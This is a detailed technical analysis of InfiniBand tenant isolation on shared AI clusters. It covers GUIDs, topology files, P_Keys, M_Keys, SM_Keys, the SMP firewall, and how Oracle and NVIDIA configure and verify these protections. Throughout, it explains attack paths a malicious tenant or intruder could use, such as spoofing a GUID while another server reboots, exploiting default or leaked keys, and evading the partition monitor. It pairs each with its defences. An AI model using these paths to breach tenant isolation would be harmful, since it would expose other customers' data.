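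Sources disagree on how hard it is to spoof a GUID. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded and spoofing as "nearly impossible". Oracle found while preparing its clusters that a user with root access to the adapter can modify them. NVIDIA's technical documents support Oracle's finding. According to the security guide, GUIDs are stored in the adapter's flash memory, and an untrusted adapter could give the SM a false one. NVIDIA's documentation for an older release of its tools also lists setting GUIDs among the operations that still work under secure firmware. The signature check keeps a tenant from replacing the adapter's firmware, but it does not protect the GUID, which is a setting. Secure Host should block changes made with these tools, because it denies them access to the adapter.

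Suppose the tenant on C changes C's GUID to A's. If A is running, the subnet manager finds the duplicate and, according to Oracle, at best disables both adapters.

The result could be worse if A is off, perhaps for a reboot, because the SM would then find the GUID only on C. Without another safeguard, it would write A's key, 0x8001, into C's adapter and into the table of the switch port it connects to. C would then pass both checks for partition 1 without altered firmware or forged packets. It could try to connect to B, though it would still lack the R_Keys for B's memory. Software that accepts any connection from within the tenant's own partition would be the most exposed.

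Several virtual machines can share an adapter, and each has a virtual GUID. UFM can keep a list of which virtual GUIDs belong to which physical ones, and NVIDIA recommends this as protection against spoofing.

### The static topology file

An operator can give the SM a file that states which GUID belongs at which switch port. Each line of this static topology file contains:

- the switch's GUID and port number
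- the GUID and port number of the device at the other end of the cable
- that device's type, either switch or adapter
- the state that the link should have

In the four-server fabric, one line would tie A's GUID to port 1 of Leaf 1, and another would tie C's GUID to port 2. If C presents A's GUID, the SM detects the mismatch and disables port 2, and A keeps working. C can no longer exploit reboots either. Oracle uses such a file on its InfiniBand clusters.

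How well the file protects against false GUIDs and device types depends on the quality of its data and how the operator uses it, so NVIDIA's security guide overstates the case when it proposes the file as a way to "entirely mitigate" them.

The static topology feature is off by default. After an administrator turns it on, OpenSM still returns to ordinary discovery if the topology file is missing or empty, according to NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API*. As with the partition file, losing this file removes the protection while the network keeps running, so an operator would want an alarm.

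The source of the GUIDs matters more. Oracle records them in the factory, before any customer touches the equipment. UFM can instead generate the file from the current fabric, which saves work but copies any false GUID already present. After a repair, UFM can also update the file to match the fabric. If C's tenant had changed its GUID to an unused value in the meantime, the change could look like a replaced card. NVIDIA provides a report of the differences, so an administrator can compare each new GUID with the repair records before accepting it.

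The device type can also go unchecked. An adapter that identifies itself as a switch could give the SM a false map of the fabric, and the type field is meant to detect this. But the field also accepts "Any", which every line in NVIDIA's sample files uses, so an operator who copies them gets the GUID check without the type check.

Even a perfect file only ties a GUID to a port and doesn't prove which device is there. If someone replaces A's adapter with another card and gives the new card A's GUID, it will pass the check. The SM also relies on the switches to report their own connections, so altered switch firmware could hide a mismatch. The file is designed to stop a tenant who only has root access to a rented server, and such a tenant can't carry out either attack.

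NVIDIA's advice gives the topology file less prominence than the guide's wording suggests. The *Practical Guidelines* list it under "Defense in depth", after the main steps. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced security profiles that configure many protections at once. The strictest, Secured Bare Metal Cloud, includes a list of allowed GUIDs, but the announcement does not mention the topology file or explain whether the list ties each GUID to a port. A plain list of valid GUIDs would keep out unknown ones but not stop C from copying A's GUID.

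### Labels and encryption keys

A P_Key is a readable label in the packet header, not a secret, despite the word "key". An attacker could also guess it, since there are only 32,768 partition numbers, whereas a common 128-bit encryption key is infeasible to guess. C stays out of partition 1 because the adapter and the switch refuse C's packets, whether or not C knows the number.

In its June 2026 announcement, NVIDIA writes that tenants on a shared fabric are "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". The separation is logical but not cryptographic. NVIDIA's security guide, last updated in May 2025, states that InfiniBand's keys are "not involved in cryptographic operations", and the company's earlier post on multilayered security states that "These keys don't encrypt data". The 2026 announcement describes the same P_Keys and mentions no new encryption that could justify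 the word "cryptographically".

NVIDIA's firmware release notes for the ConnectX-7 list encryption and secure boot separately for each model. One InfiniBand card with four ConnectX-7 chips has secure boot enabled and encryption disabled. Since the standard requires every adapter to check partitions, that card must be able to check them with encryption disabled.

The difference matters when a packet reaches the wrong tenant. If a switch copied A's gradients to D, cryptographic separation would leave D with only encrypted data, whereas with P_Keys D would get the gradients themselves if its adapter had been modified to ignore the check. A customer who took NVIDIA's sentence literally might wrongly decide not to encrypt sensitive traffic.

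Oracle's *InfiniBand Security*, a short set of guidelines for server owners, understates what partitions can do. It warns that partitioning "does not protect an InfiniBand fabric" and only isolates virtual machines on one host, but Oracle itself uses partitions between bare-metal servers.

### Lee and Kim's proposal for real keys

In 2007, Lee and Kim proposed adding cryptography to InfiniBand. They pointed out that an attacker who captures a packet can read its keys and use them in forged packets. Their scheme keeps the P_Key as a label and adds a secret key that is never sent unencrypted.

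In one version of the proposal, all members of a partition share a secret key, which protects them from outsiders but not from one another. In the other, each connection between two queue pairs has its own key, so a stolen R_Key is useless to anyone outside that connection, even in the same partition.

The sender uses the standard method AES-GCM to encrypt the packet and compute an authentication tag, a short value that nobody can reliably produce without the secret key. If someone alters the packet, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the packet. InfiniBand packets normally carry two checksums, and Lee and Kim replace the one that stays the same from end to end with the tag. The receiver checks a reserved header field to see whether to expect a checksum or a tag. The packet format doesn't change, and older equipment can keep using checksums.

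The delay estimates come from a simulation; no hardware was built. The simulation assumed 320 nanoseconds of extra delay per packet, based on a published encryption chip design. This raised the average delay by 12.4 percent for 64-byte packets and 0.7 percent for 1,024-byte packets.

Those percentages would not hold on a modern fabric. Lee and Kim found that the relative delay grew on faster links, because the 320 nanoseconds stayed fixed while everything else got faster. At Oracle's figure of about 500 nanoseconds per switch, a packet crossing three switches spends about 1,500 nanoseconds in them, and another 320 would add roughly a fifth. Newer chips can probably encrypt faster than the 2007 design. The extra delay also matters less for large transfers, since the hardware can work on many blocks at once.

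The tag is a weaker point because the checksum field holds only 32 bits, so an attacker who sends random tags will succeed after about 2³¹ attempts on average. Lee and Kim calculated that this would take a little under three hours on a 2.5 Gb/s link. For an 800 Gb/s link, which the current standard supports, the same calculation gives about 26 seconds. The attempts would cause a huge number of authentication errors, and Lee and Kim relied on the operator noticing them. A modern version would need a longer tag and therefore a change to the packet format.

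The scheme also needs a number that never repeats under the same key, and Lee and Kim used the packet's sequence number. If two packets share both a key and a number, an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel out the encryption and learn something about the contents. Sequence numbers would often repeat if a whole partition shared one key, so they added a 128-bit random number for each connection. They considered a separate key for each connection sufficient without the random number. But InfiniBand sequence numbers have only 24 bits, and at the packet rate they assumed, a busy connection would use them all in about a minute (2²⁴ ÷ 2¹⁸ = 64 seconds) and then need a new key.

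A valid tag also does not prove that a packet is new. An attacker could record a valid packet and send it again, so Lee and Kim suggested adding time stamps so that the receiver could reject old packets.

None of this would do much to protect a tenant from the operator. In Lee and Kim's design, each adapter leaves the factory with a secret key, and the manufacturer gives a copy to the cluster's administrator. The SM uses these keys to distribute all the others, including those that protect connection setup, so whoever controls the SM could decrypt the traffic. The proposal would protect tenants only from one another and from someone tapping a cable, unlike end-to-end encryption that a tenant sets up itself.

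### What the newer standards added

The InfiniBand Trade Association, which maintains the standard, has since added some security features, but apparently nothing like Lee and Kim's scheme. Its *Unveils Key Enhancements in Volume 1 Release 1.8 Specification* (2024) advertised "Enhanced Security for RDMA Fabrics". Its overview of that release, *What's new* (2024), shows that the phrase refers to two changes.

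One measure is a key for network probes, small packets that measure congestion. The other is an extra check when a program changes a queue pair's settings. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a malicious program could damage another program's connection on the same machine. The check requires a program to supply the right destination before it can make the change. Both measures are sensible, but they leave ordinary data packets unencrypted and give the receiver no cryptographic proof of who sent them.

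Release 2.0, from July 2025, went no further. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's new* (2025) again lists key management for network probes, and its other changes concern speed, larger switches, cables and telemetry. When the InfiniBand Trade Association (2025) announced the release that November, the highlights did not include encryption or packet authentication. These summaries could omit small changes, since the first volume alone runs to 2,156 pages, and only members can read the full text. But packet encryption would affect every adapter on the market, so the association is very unlikely to have added it without saying so.

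## What stops an impostor from acting as the subnet manager?

Any server on an InfiniBand fabric can run subnet manager (SM) software, and partitions don't stop a tenant from using it to send commands to devices. Operators rely on management keys, which a device requires before it accepts a command, and on blocking these commands in the tenants' adapters. Together, these protections work well against a tenant. But most of them are off by default, and the keys cross the fabric unencrypted.

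### How the fabric chooses its manager

When an SM starts up, it first looks for other SMs. The one with the highest priority, a number from 0 to 15 that its administrator sets, becomes the master. If two have the same priority, the one with the lower GUID wins, according to NVIDIA. The others stand by and keep polling the master. NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties* gives a normal polling interval of 10 seconds and says a standby treats the master as gone after four failed polls, so it needs roughly 40 seconds to notice a failure.

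These rules settle conflicts between legitimate SMs. Suppose the tenant on server C, in the same four-server fabric, starts OpenSM with priority 15. UFM's SM defaults to 15, the highest priority, and Oracle also runs its SM at the highest priority, so C can only tie with the real SM. Their GUIDs then break the tie, and C may be able to change its own. If C won, it would take over configuring the fabric from the real SM.

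### The M_Key and its protection levels

The management key (M_Key) is a 64-bit number that the SM writes into every adapter port and switch. From then on, a command to change a device's configuration must have the same number in its header. According to NVIDIA's *Security Features*, the device compares the two numbers and drops the packet if they differ. It can also send the SM a trap. If C sends Leaf 1 a new forwarding table without the right key, Leaf 1 discards it, even if C has won the election.

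The SM also sets a protection level, which determines what a device will do for someone without the key:

| Protection level | Reveals its settings? | Reveals the M_Key? | Accepts changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 or 3 | No | No | No |

Level 0 gives almost no protection, because C can ask a device for its port settings, find the M_Key in the reply and use it in the next command. NVIDIA's *IB Security Verification REST API*, which checks an operator's configuration, reports this level as an error. Level 1 prevents forged changes but still lets C map the fabric. NVIDIA recommends level 2, although the operator's own diagnostic tools then need the keys too.

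All this assumes that the device does the check properly. Haralanov (2011), in *IB/qib*, corrected how a Linux driver for QLogic adapters interpreted the protection level when it filled in the M_Key field of its replies. So on some adapters, at least at that time, a driver on the server handled part of this work, and a tenant with root access can replace a driver. Adapters that do the check in firmware are safer, as long as the tenant cannot replace the firmware.

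### The lease period

M_Keys could lock out the operator. If the SM's server fails and nobody has a copy of the keys, a replacement SM cannot configure anything. The standard therefore includes a lease period, after which a device gives up its protection:

1. A device receives a command with the wrong M_Key. It drops the command, reports it to the SM and starts a timer.
2. If the SM responds in time, the protection continues.
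3. If the timer runs out, the device sets its protection level to zero, according to an HP manual hosted by ManualsOnline. Any SM can then read the M_Key and take over the device.

The lease timer starts when an impostor sends a wrong key, not when the SM goes down, and it runs out only if the real SM fails to respond for the whole lease period. UFM's default is 60 seconds. If C sent its wrong key just after the master failed, a standby would detect the failure after about 40 seconds and have about 20 left to respond, which is probably enough on a healthy fabric but not a generous margin. The other management keys have lease periods too, and some of NVIDIA's sample configurations set these to 10 seconds, which would run out before a standby detected the failure. NVIDIA's security guide recommends 60 seconds for most of them.

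A lease period of zero never runs out, which removes the opening for an impostor but makes lost keys a serious problem. NVIDIA warns that if an operator uninstalls UFM without first turning off per-device M_Keys, the new SM and all diagnostic tools may be unable to send management packets. When per-device keys are on, the SM changes a lease period of zero to 60 seconds. NVIDIA evidently considers a lockout a greater danger than an impostor, which seems right for operators who also block management packets from tenants.

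A restart can also leave a device unprotected. The HP manual lists storing the M_Key in permanent memory as an optional device capability. A device without it presumably restarts with no key and accepts the first SM that reaches it.

### The SM_Key and the list of allowed managers

The M_Key does not stop C from winning the election and making the real SM stand down. The fabric would then have no SM maintaining it, even if C couldn't configure a single switch. The SM_Key, a 64-bit number that all of the operator's SMs share, is meant to prevent this. When the real SM discovers another SM, it queries that SM and compares the SM_Key in the reply with its own. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's *Security Features*, if the keys differ, the real SM ignores the other SM and logs it.

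The SM_Key works only if the impostor doesn't know it, so it gives no real protection if the operator never changes the default. In NVIDIA's UFM the default is 1, and *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties*, updated in July 2025, lists the same value for the company's UFM appliance.

NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, written for operators of multi-tenant sites, requires a random SM_Key, but the method it suggests for making one is poor. The method joins four random numbers from the Linux command line, each below 32,768, which gives at most 60 random bits instead of 64. The generator also isn't designed for making secrets, so the key is probably easier to predict than its length suggests. A cryptographic random number generator would be better.

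The operator can also list the GUIDs of the ports where an SM may run. The real SM ignores takeover requests from any other port. A value of zero means no other SM may run, which suits a fabric without a standby. The list is off by default. It also relies on ports reporting their true GUIDs, so C might get past it by copying the GUID of a standby that is switched off. C would still need the SM_Key, which is a good reason to use both the list and the key.

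Neither measure helps while the real SM is down, because it is the real SM that does the refusing.

### The SMP firewall

Oracle worried about that situation and turned on a further protection in its customers' adapters. The SMP firewall, which NVIDIA also calls the SMP blocker, gives the adapter's firmware sole control of the part that handles subnet management packets (SMPs). Software on the server can no longer send or receive SMPs. The adapter's own agent still responds to the real subnet manager, so the server works normally.

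Of these measures, the firewall protects best against a tenant. With it on, C can't take part in an election, start a lease timer by sending a wrong key, or reach a switch that has just restarted before the SM does. Even if C had stolen every M_Key on the fabric, it couldn't send an SMP from its own adapter.

This protection depends on the adapter's firmware and on the lock that guards its settings. A tenant who could install altered firmware or change the setting could remove the block. NVIDIA tells operators to prevent tenants from changing the setting by using Secure Host, which locks an adapter's permanent settings. Oracle sets the firewall and locks it with a private key before it hands over a server.

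Operators also have to apply the firewall everywhere. NVIDIA advises turning it on for every server that doesn't run an SM, but the same guidelines list it among extra measures to use "only when relevant". One forgotten storage server would let an intruder send SMPs. The firewall also has no effect on a switch with altered firmware, because switches have no tenant's adapter in front of them. In both cases, the M_Keys are the main obstacle left.

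### M_Keys at Los Alamos in 2014

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran into the impostor problem on supercomputers that had no hostile tenants. Coulter (2014) explains in *L M N O P Keys* that the laboratory wanted to use software that speeds up communication among many servers, but the software had to send management packets to set up its groups. Linux could not tell harmless management packets from dangerous ones, so the administrators had to let ordinary users send both.

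Coulter warned that a user could then flood the fabric, disable ports (including the SM's own) or start a rogue SM.

The laboratory responded by turning on M_Keys at protection level 2, together with an SM_Key and a key for sensitive queries. On Coulter's slides, all three keys have the value 3. This may have been a placeholder, but if it wasn't, a user could have guessed the keys in a few tries. The slides also show the M_Key copied into the settings of the diagnostic tools, which needed it to keep working, so an intruder could look for the key in those files too.

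The lease period also differed from its configured value. The administrators set it to 604,800 seconds, or one week, but a device on the fabric reported 14,976, a little over four hours. The cause was probably the size of the field, which holds values only up to 65,535. Larger values wrap around, and 604,800 − 9 × 65,536 is exactly 14,976. An operator can catch this kind of mistake by reading the value back from a device, but the configuration file would still show a week.

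There was also "unexpected fallout". The SM's log from March 2014 shows three core switches reporting wrong M_Keys within a second. Coulter's slides do not give the cause, but one of the laboratory's own tools that did not have the key yet seems more likely than an attack.

### Guessing a key

A 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and an attacker has to try half of them on average. At a million tries a second, this takes

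2⁶³ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 292,000 years.

The device can also report each wrong key to the SM, so an attacker could hardly keep trying keys unnoticed. But when the same sender keeps failing, the SM logs only some of the reports (the 10th, 20th, 50th, 100th and so on), so there may be many more attempts than log entries.

Shorter keys take much less time to guess. On older InfiniBand switches, Oracle had administrators set a 48-bit M_Key, which Oracle's *setsmmkey Command* describes as a value "used like a password". Guessing it at the same rate would still take about four and a half years on average, but people also choose passwords that are easy to remember, and Oracle recommended an "easily readable" key. The word "readable" probably distinguished it from a secret M_Key, an idea Oracle was working on by 2012.

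Trying every value of a random 64-bit key is impractical, so an attacker would look for a key that the operator left at its default, or one that can be read from a device, captured crossing the fabric or copied from the subnet manager's files.

### Default keys and calculated keys

NVIDIA's security guide states that the SM "creates a unique M_Key value for each node". UFM can do this, but by default it sets the M_Key to zero, which turns the feature off, and the setting for separate keys is also off. An operator who installs UFM and changes nothing therefore has no M_Keys. NVIDIA's strictest security profile turns on all the management keys with random values, which should make this mistake less common.

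An operator can use one M_Key for the whole fabric or a different one for each device. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use a single key, while Oracle itself uses one per device and replaces them daily. A single key is easier to manage because every tool needs just one number, but anyone who obtains it from one device can reconfigure them all. With separate keys, someone who obtains the M_Key of C's adapter can't use it to reconfigure Leaf 1.

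The SM can derive a separate M_Key for each port by hashing the port's GUID with one secret number, called a seed. GUIDs aren't secret, so anyone who learns the seed can calculate every M_Key on the fabric. According to the older edition of NVIDIA's manual, the seed was set to 1 if an operator turned on separate keys without choosing one. The keys were all different, but an attacker who knew the method could have calculated them. The current version picks a random seed in this case and raises the protection level to 2 if it was 0.

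UFM keeps its own configuration file and may overwrite the M_Key settings in the SM's file when UFM starts. An administrator who turned on separate keys only in the SM's file could later find them turned off.

NVIDIA added periodic key replacement in UFM 6.21.0. At each update, the SM makes a new key for every port from fresh random data, the port's GUID and the key type. NVIDIA recommends updating the keys every 24 hours and allows intervals as short as 10 minutes. Replacement works only on devices that can hold two keys at once. Other devices keep their old keys, so an operator of a mixed fabric cannot assume that a leaked key will expire.

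### Keys in clear text

Lee, Kim and Yousif point out in *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture* that InfiniBand packets carry keys, including the M_Key, as plain text, and that a leaked M_Key "controls almost everything in a subnet". NVIDIA's current manual describes the same mechanism, in which the device compares the key in the packet header with the one it has stored.

However, NVIDIA ends its post on multilayered security by praising InfiniBand's "encrypted key exchanges". It doesn't explain what these are, and elsewhere in the post it describes the keys as access tokens that don't encrypt data. The phrase looks like loose marketing language, so operators should not assume that key exchanges are encrypted.

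An ordinary tenant can't easily capture other devices' M_Keys, because switches deliver an SMP only to the device it is meant for. But C's adapter receives the packets that configure C, and if the whole fabric uses a single M_Key, those packets contain the key for every other device. Software on C could see them if the adapter relies on a driver to handle SMPs, while the SMP firewall is designed to prevent this.

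Someone who controls a switch or taps a cable is in a much better position. Most of the SM's packets pass through the switch nearest to it, so altered firmware there could collect the M_Keys of most of the fabric, even if every device had its own. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that giving each port a different M_Key doesn't fundamentally solve the problem of exposed keys. Replacing the keys regularly doesn't solve it either, because the SM sends the new keys over the same links. Regular replacement does help against an attacker who obtained the keys once, for example from an old backup, and has no continuing access.

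### Keys in the manager's files

The easiest place to steal M_Keys is the SM's own server. NVIDIA documents that its diagnostic tool ibdiagnet finds a single fabric-wide key in the SM's configuration file, and separate keys in a text file in the SM's cache directory that lists each device's GUID next to its key. Similar files hold the keys for other kinds of management packet. The SM rewrites these files after each periodic update.

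The tools need to read these files to work, so the operator can only limit who has access to them. When UFM runs on a pair of servers for reliability, it also copies its configuration file to the standby, and this file can include the seed from which the SM calculates the M_Keys. That copy needs the same protection as the original, as do backups and any log or support file that an engineer sends to a vendor with the keys still in it.

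### Keys for other management packets

NVIDIA's equipment has further keys for management datagrams other than SMPs, most of them also 64 bits long:

| Key | What it protects | Separate key for each |
|---|---|---|
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to subnet administration, such as deleting records | Fabric or tenant |
| Service_Key | Announcements that a service is available, such as the SHARP manager | Service |
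| VS_Key | Packets from NVIDIA's diagnostic tools | Port |
| CC_Key | Settings for congestion control | Port |
| N2N_Key | Messages between devices about routing and failed links | Link |
| AM_Key | SHARP settings sent by the SHARP manager | Fabric |
| Job_Key | SHARP settings that devices send each other | Job |

A further key, the PM_Key, can restrict access to traffic counters.

Turning on the M_Key does not turn on the other keys. The VS_Key, for example, is off by default in UFM, and the operator has to enable most of the others individually unless a security profile does it. If the operator doesn't set a second seed, the SM also uses the M_Key setting for the VS_Key and CC_Key, so an attacker who learns that value can use it against all three.

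### Limits on queries

The SMP firewall doesn't block other management packets, because tenants need them to request paths from subnet administration. C can therefore send the SM as many queries as its adapter can produce. If the SM became too busy to respond to reports of wrong keys, lease timers could run out. But C would need a second machine without the SMP firewall to start those timers.

UFM has a tool against this, the MAD Limiter. Oracle uses such limiters on the SM's own adapter to cap the total rate of management packets, the rate from each server and the size of short bursts. NVIDIA's version identifies senders by their LID. It is off by default, and an error in NVIDIA's *Optional Configurations* could keep it off, because the line given for enabling the limiter sets it to "false". NVIDIA's verification tool warns when the value is false, so an operator who runs it should catch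 the error.

Other settings restrict C's queries. A query with an SA_Key of zero counts as untrusted, and one with a wrong key gets no reply and triggers a report. By default, untrusted queries can still retrieve a good deal of information. An optional stricter mode, called the enhanced trust model, allows only a short list of them. C can then request the path between two named ports, but not a list of all paths, which would reveal what else is on the fabric. The stricter mode also limits what one port can register with the SM, by default to 128 multicast groups (groups of ports that receive the same packets), 32 services and 32 event subscriptions.

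C might also make requests on behalf of another machine, such as a request to delete a record that belongs to A. In the stricter mode, the SM rejects such requests unless they include the SA_Key. Even without that mode, the SM drops a query that contains both forms of sender address if the two belong to different ports.

### An intruder on the manager's server

A switch can't distinguish the operator's SM from an intruder's program that has the same keys. An intruder who controls the SM's server therefore doesn't need to win an election or guess a key. The intruder can read the keys from the server's files, or change the configuration and let the real SM send the commands. Replacing the keys periodically doesn't shut the intruder out, because this server makes the new ones. The list of allowed managers doesn't help either, because it includes the server's GUID. The SMP firewall can't be turned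 on for the server's adapter, since the SM has to send SMPs.

The management console's password may matter more than the length of any M_Key. UFM has a default administrator password, which NVIDIA prints in a runbook that tells operators to change it, but the new one can be as short as four characters. Anyone with the password could move C into A's partition through the normal interface, and every device would accept the change because it came from the real SM.

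Nor do these keys protect a tenant from the legitimate operator, whose SM every adapter obeys by design.

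## How do cloud operators configure and check these protections?

Most of these protections are off by default, so a tenant's isolation depends on which ones the operator turns on and whether anyone checks that they stay on. Oracle has described how it does this on its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 AI servers. UFM offers other operators much of the same configuration as a ready-made profile. NVIDIA also supplies tools that check the result, but their reports go to the operator rather than the tenant.

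### A server's life in Oracle's clusters

Oracle's first AI clusters used Ethernet for RDMA. When it added InfiniBand, Oracle kept finding high-level overviews of the technology's security that didn't answer an operator's practical questions. It asked its hardware vendor about undocumented details, joined the InfiniBand Trade Association to read the full standard, and tested the protections in a lab before automating them. A server now goes through these steps:

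1. In the factory, Oracle's manufacturing teams record the GUIDs of all switches and servers while they test the assembled racks. The GUIDs go into an inventory system, which is the authority on which ones are genuine.

2. The control plane, the software that allocates servers to customers, combines these GUIDs with the planned cabling to generate the static topology file. This file is the subnet manager's (SM's) authority on which device belongs at which switch port.

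3. While preparing a server for a customer, Oracle locks the SMP firewall on. Oracle alone decides this setting.

4. When a customer creates a cluster, the control plane gives it a P_Key of its own. When the customer adds a server, the control plane sends the GUIDs of the server's adapters to the SM. The control plane is the authority on who belongs to which cluster, and the SM writes the matching keys into the adapters and switches. The server becomes a full member of the customer's partition and stays a limited member of the default one.

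5. While the customer uses the server, the SM generates a new M_Key for each device every day. It is the authority on these keys. The control plane periodically reconciles its own membership records with the SM's.

6. When the customer gives up the server, the control plane removes its GUIDs from the partition in the SM. The server can then no longer reach the rest of the cluster.

At every step, Oracle's records take priority over what a device reports about itself, so the design depends on those records being correct. A wrong GUID in the inventory does limited harm, because the SM disables the link and someone will notice that a server is offline. A wrong partition assignment is worse. In the four-server fabric, if the control plane put D in the same partition as A and B, the SM would apply the assignment, and reconciliation would not detect the error because both sets of records would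 agree.

Oracle does not say how often reconciliation runs, or whether it includes reading the partition tables back from the switches and adapters. It also does not describe what happens if the removal in step 6 fails partway. If a new customer received the server before the SM had removed the old key, that customer could reach the previous customer's cluster.

### NVIDIA's three profiles

Oracle configured its protections one setting at a time. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced three profiles. An administrator picks one, and UFM changes the settings. NVIDIA says this cuts the work from hours or days to minutes. NVIDIA's manual lists the profiles as modes 0, 1 and 2, and mode 0, the default, seems to be the one named General in the announcement. The table shows what each profile turns on. An operator can still turn on the other protections by hand.

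| Protection | General | Bare Metal Cloud | Secured Bare Metal Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited membership of the default partition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra checks on partition members | No | Yes | Yes |
| M_Key, SM_Key, SA_Key, VS_Key, CC_Key, N2N_Key and SHARP job keys, with random seeds | No | No | Yes |
| Service_Key for the SHARP manager | No | No | Yes |
| Enhanced trust model and registration limits | No | No | Yes |
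| MAD Limiter | No | No | Yes |
| M_Key required for NVIDIA's firmware tools | No | No | Yes |
| List of ports allowed to run an SM | No | No | Yes, and UFM will not start without it |
| Static topology file | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| SMP firewall | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The extra checks look for two mistakes. One is a set of adapters, presumably those of a single server, that don't all have the same P_Key. Checking for this would catch a server with one adapter still in a previous customer's partition. The other is a port with two partitions assigned to the first entry of its table, although that entry can hold only one.

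The Bare Metal Cloud profile is weaker than its name suggests. NVIDIA's announcement describes it as tailored to multi-tenant clouds and, in the same passage, says that port settings are accessible only with the M_Key. But according to the manual, only the Secured profile includes M_Keys. If an operator chose Bare Metal Cloud and did nothing else, a tenant with root access could try to rewrite the partitions. The sample report from NVIDIA's own checking tool seems to reflect this weakness. When the tool finds UFM in single-tenant mode, the report recommends mode 2, not mode 1, for a fabric with several tenants.

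With the Secured profile, the subnet manager doesn't start if the list of allowed SMs is missing, which is good because an operator can't overlook that failure. But the network keeps running if the partition file or the topology file is lost.

The "GUID-based access control" in the announcement may refer to the same list, since the manual mentions no list of permitted adapters. If so, the profile doesn't even keep out adapters with unknown GUIDs. The announcement also lists the PM_Key and AM_Key among the keys the profile turns on, but the manual omits them, so an operator should check those two separately.

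No profile includes the topology file or the SMP firewall, probably for practical reasons. The file needs data about a particular site. The firewall is a setting in each server's adapter, and in NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines*, operators change it with a separate command for each device. An operator who applies only the strictest profile therefore lacks two protections that Oracle relies on.

Two operators using the same profile may also have different settings if they run different versions of UFM, because NVIDIA adds new protections to the profiles as it releases them. UFM 6.21 already had an earlier Bare Metal Cloud mode. If an administrator turns off the Secured profile, perhaps to track down a fault, UFM restores the previous values, which may well be the insecure defaults.

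### Continuous Security Verification

NVIDIA announced Continuous Security Verification together with the profiles. This check gives the operator a "Security Health Score" and instructions for fixing any problems. UFM 6.25.1 added it, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*.

The check reads two configuration files, one for the SM and one for UFM. It also examines the partition settings, but only if the administrator requests it. The announcement also mentions "log-based auditing" but doesn't name the logs. The report sorts its findings into errors, warnings and information, and gives each problem's source and a suggested fix. NVIDIA's technical documentation doesn't describe a numerical score, so it is unclear how much a missing M_Key would lower a score compared with, say, a missing rate limit.

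A report may also show no problems because the administrator requested too little detail. By default, the programming interface returns only errors. In NVIDIA's sample, an M_Key protection level of 0 is classed as an error, but a switch port with full membership of the default partition is only a warning, and the finding that UFM assumes a single tenant is only information. An operator who had left a shared fabric in single-tenant mode would therefore learn of it only from the most detailed version of the report.

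In NVIDIA's *Security Tab*, an administrator opens a page in UFM, chooses the level of detail and clicks a button to run each report, so "continuous" is a generous description. An operator who wants regular checks could schedule a script to call the programming interface.

The check is worth running because InfiniBand has many settings and the check catches forgotten ones. But a good score reflects only the files on the operator's own server. Most changes to UFM's settings take effect only after a restart, so a corrected file can pass while the running software still uses the old value. A device may also hold a different value from the one in the file, as happened with the lease period at Los Alamos.

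The larger problem for a tenant is that the operator controls the whole process. The operator chooses when to run the check, owns the files and receives a report without a digital signature. A tenant who got a copy of a report showing no errors could not tell which fabric it came from, or whether someone had changed the settings after the check.

### Partition assignment with NICo

Software separate from the profiles assigns servers to customers. Oracle uses its own control plane for this in its cloud. For other operators, NVIDIA offers NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), which manages bare-metal servers and assigns their partitions through UFM. Tenants have a more active role in the process NVIDIA's guide describes than in the one Oracle describes.

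A tenant first creates a partition, typically one for each workload. NICo picks a free P_Key from a pool the operator has set aside. The tenant can request a specific P_Key, but NICo rejects any that is already in use or reserved for automatic assignment. OpenSM merges partitions that have the same P_Key, so the operator must also keep the pool clear of P_Keys used by partitions created directly in UFM.

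The tenant then chooses a partition for each InfiniBand port on its server. NICo checks that the partition exists and belongs to that tenant, then saves the choice in its database. This database is the authoritative record of which partition each port should be in.

A background program, the fabric monitor, makes UFM match the database. Every 60 seconds by default, it reads the partition members from UFM and compares them with the tenants' choices. It adds any GUID that is missing and removes any that no current server accounts for. If it has changed something, it runs again after about a second to check whether UFM has applied the change. A tenant's server counts as ready only after UFM matches the database.

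When a tenant releases a server, NICo marks it as awaiting cleanup and doesn't assign it to another tenant until the monitor confirms that UFM has removed all the server's GUIDs from the old partitions.

The monitor also gives some protection against an intruder in UFM. If someone with the UFM password added C to A's partition, NICo should remove C within about a minute. The intruder could keep adding C back, but NICo counts the changes it makes, and NVIDIA tells operators to treat any changes on an otherwise stable fabric as an anomaly. However, the monitor removes GUIDs only from partitions in NICo's own pool, so an intruder might get around it by creating a partition with a number outside the pool and adding both A and C to it.

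NICo has no single command that tells an operator whether partitioning works. The guide gives a checklist instead:

1. NICo can reach UFM, and the monitor is running.
2. Every partition that tenants have created exists in UFM and has finished updating.
3. Each port on a server is in the intended partition, both in NICo's record and in UFM's current table.
4. No server lacks a P_Key it should have or has one it shouldn't.
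5. No server is still awaiting cleanup.

NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* describes a separate setting that turns the monitor on. The partition guide doesn't mention this setting, so an operator who followed only the guide might have no monitor, depending on the version. Checking the first item would reveal this.

The third item in the checklist compares two records that both come from UFM, because NICo's record of a port is whatever the monitor last read from UFM. The checklist can therefore find a disagreement between NICo and UFM, but it can't detect a switch whose table differs from the one UFM reports.

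NVIDIA lists several limitations of NICo. It contacts only one UFM address, so it depends on UFM's own failover to a backup server. It cannot yet control SHARP or the membership type of the default partition. If NICo finds that a tenant's port has full membership in that partition, it raises a security alert, but the operator has to correct the setting in UFM. NICo also doesn't let anyone choose between full and limited membership when creating a partition. This hardly matters for training, where all servers need to reach one another, but it means NICo cannot be used to set up shared storage whose clients are isolated from one another.

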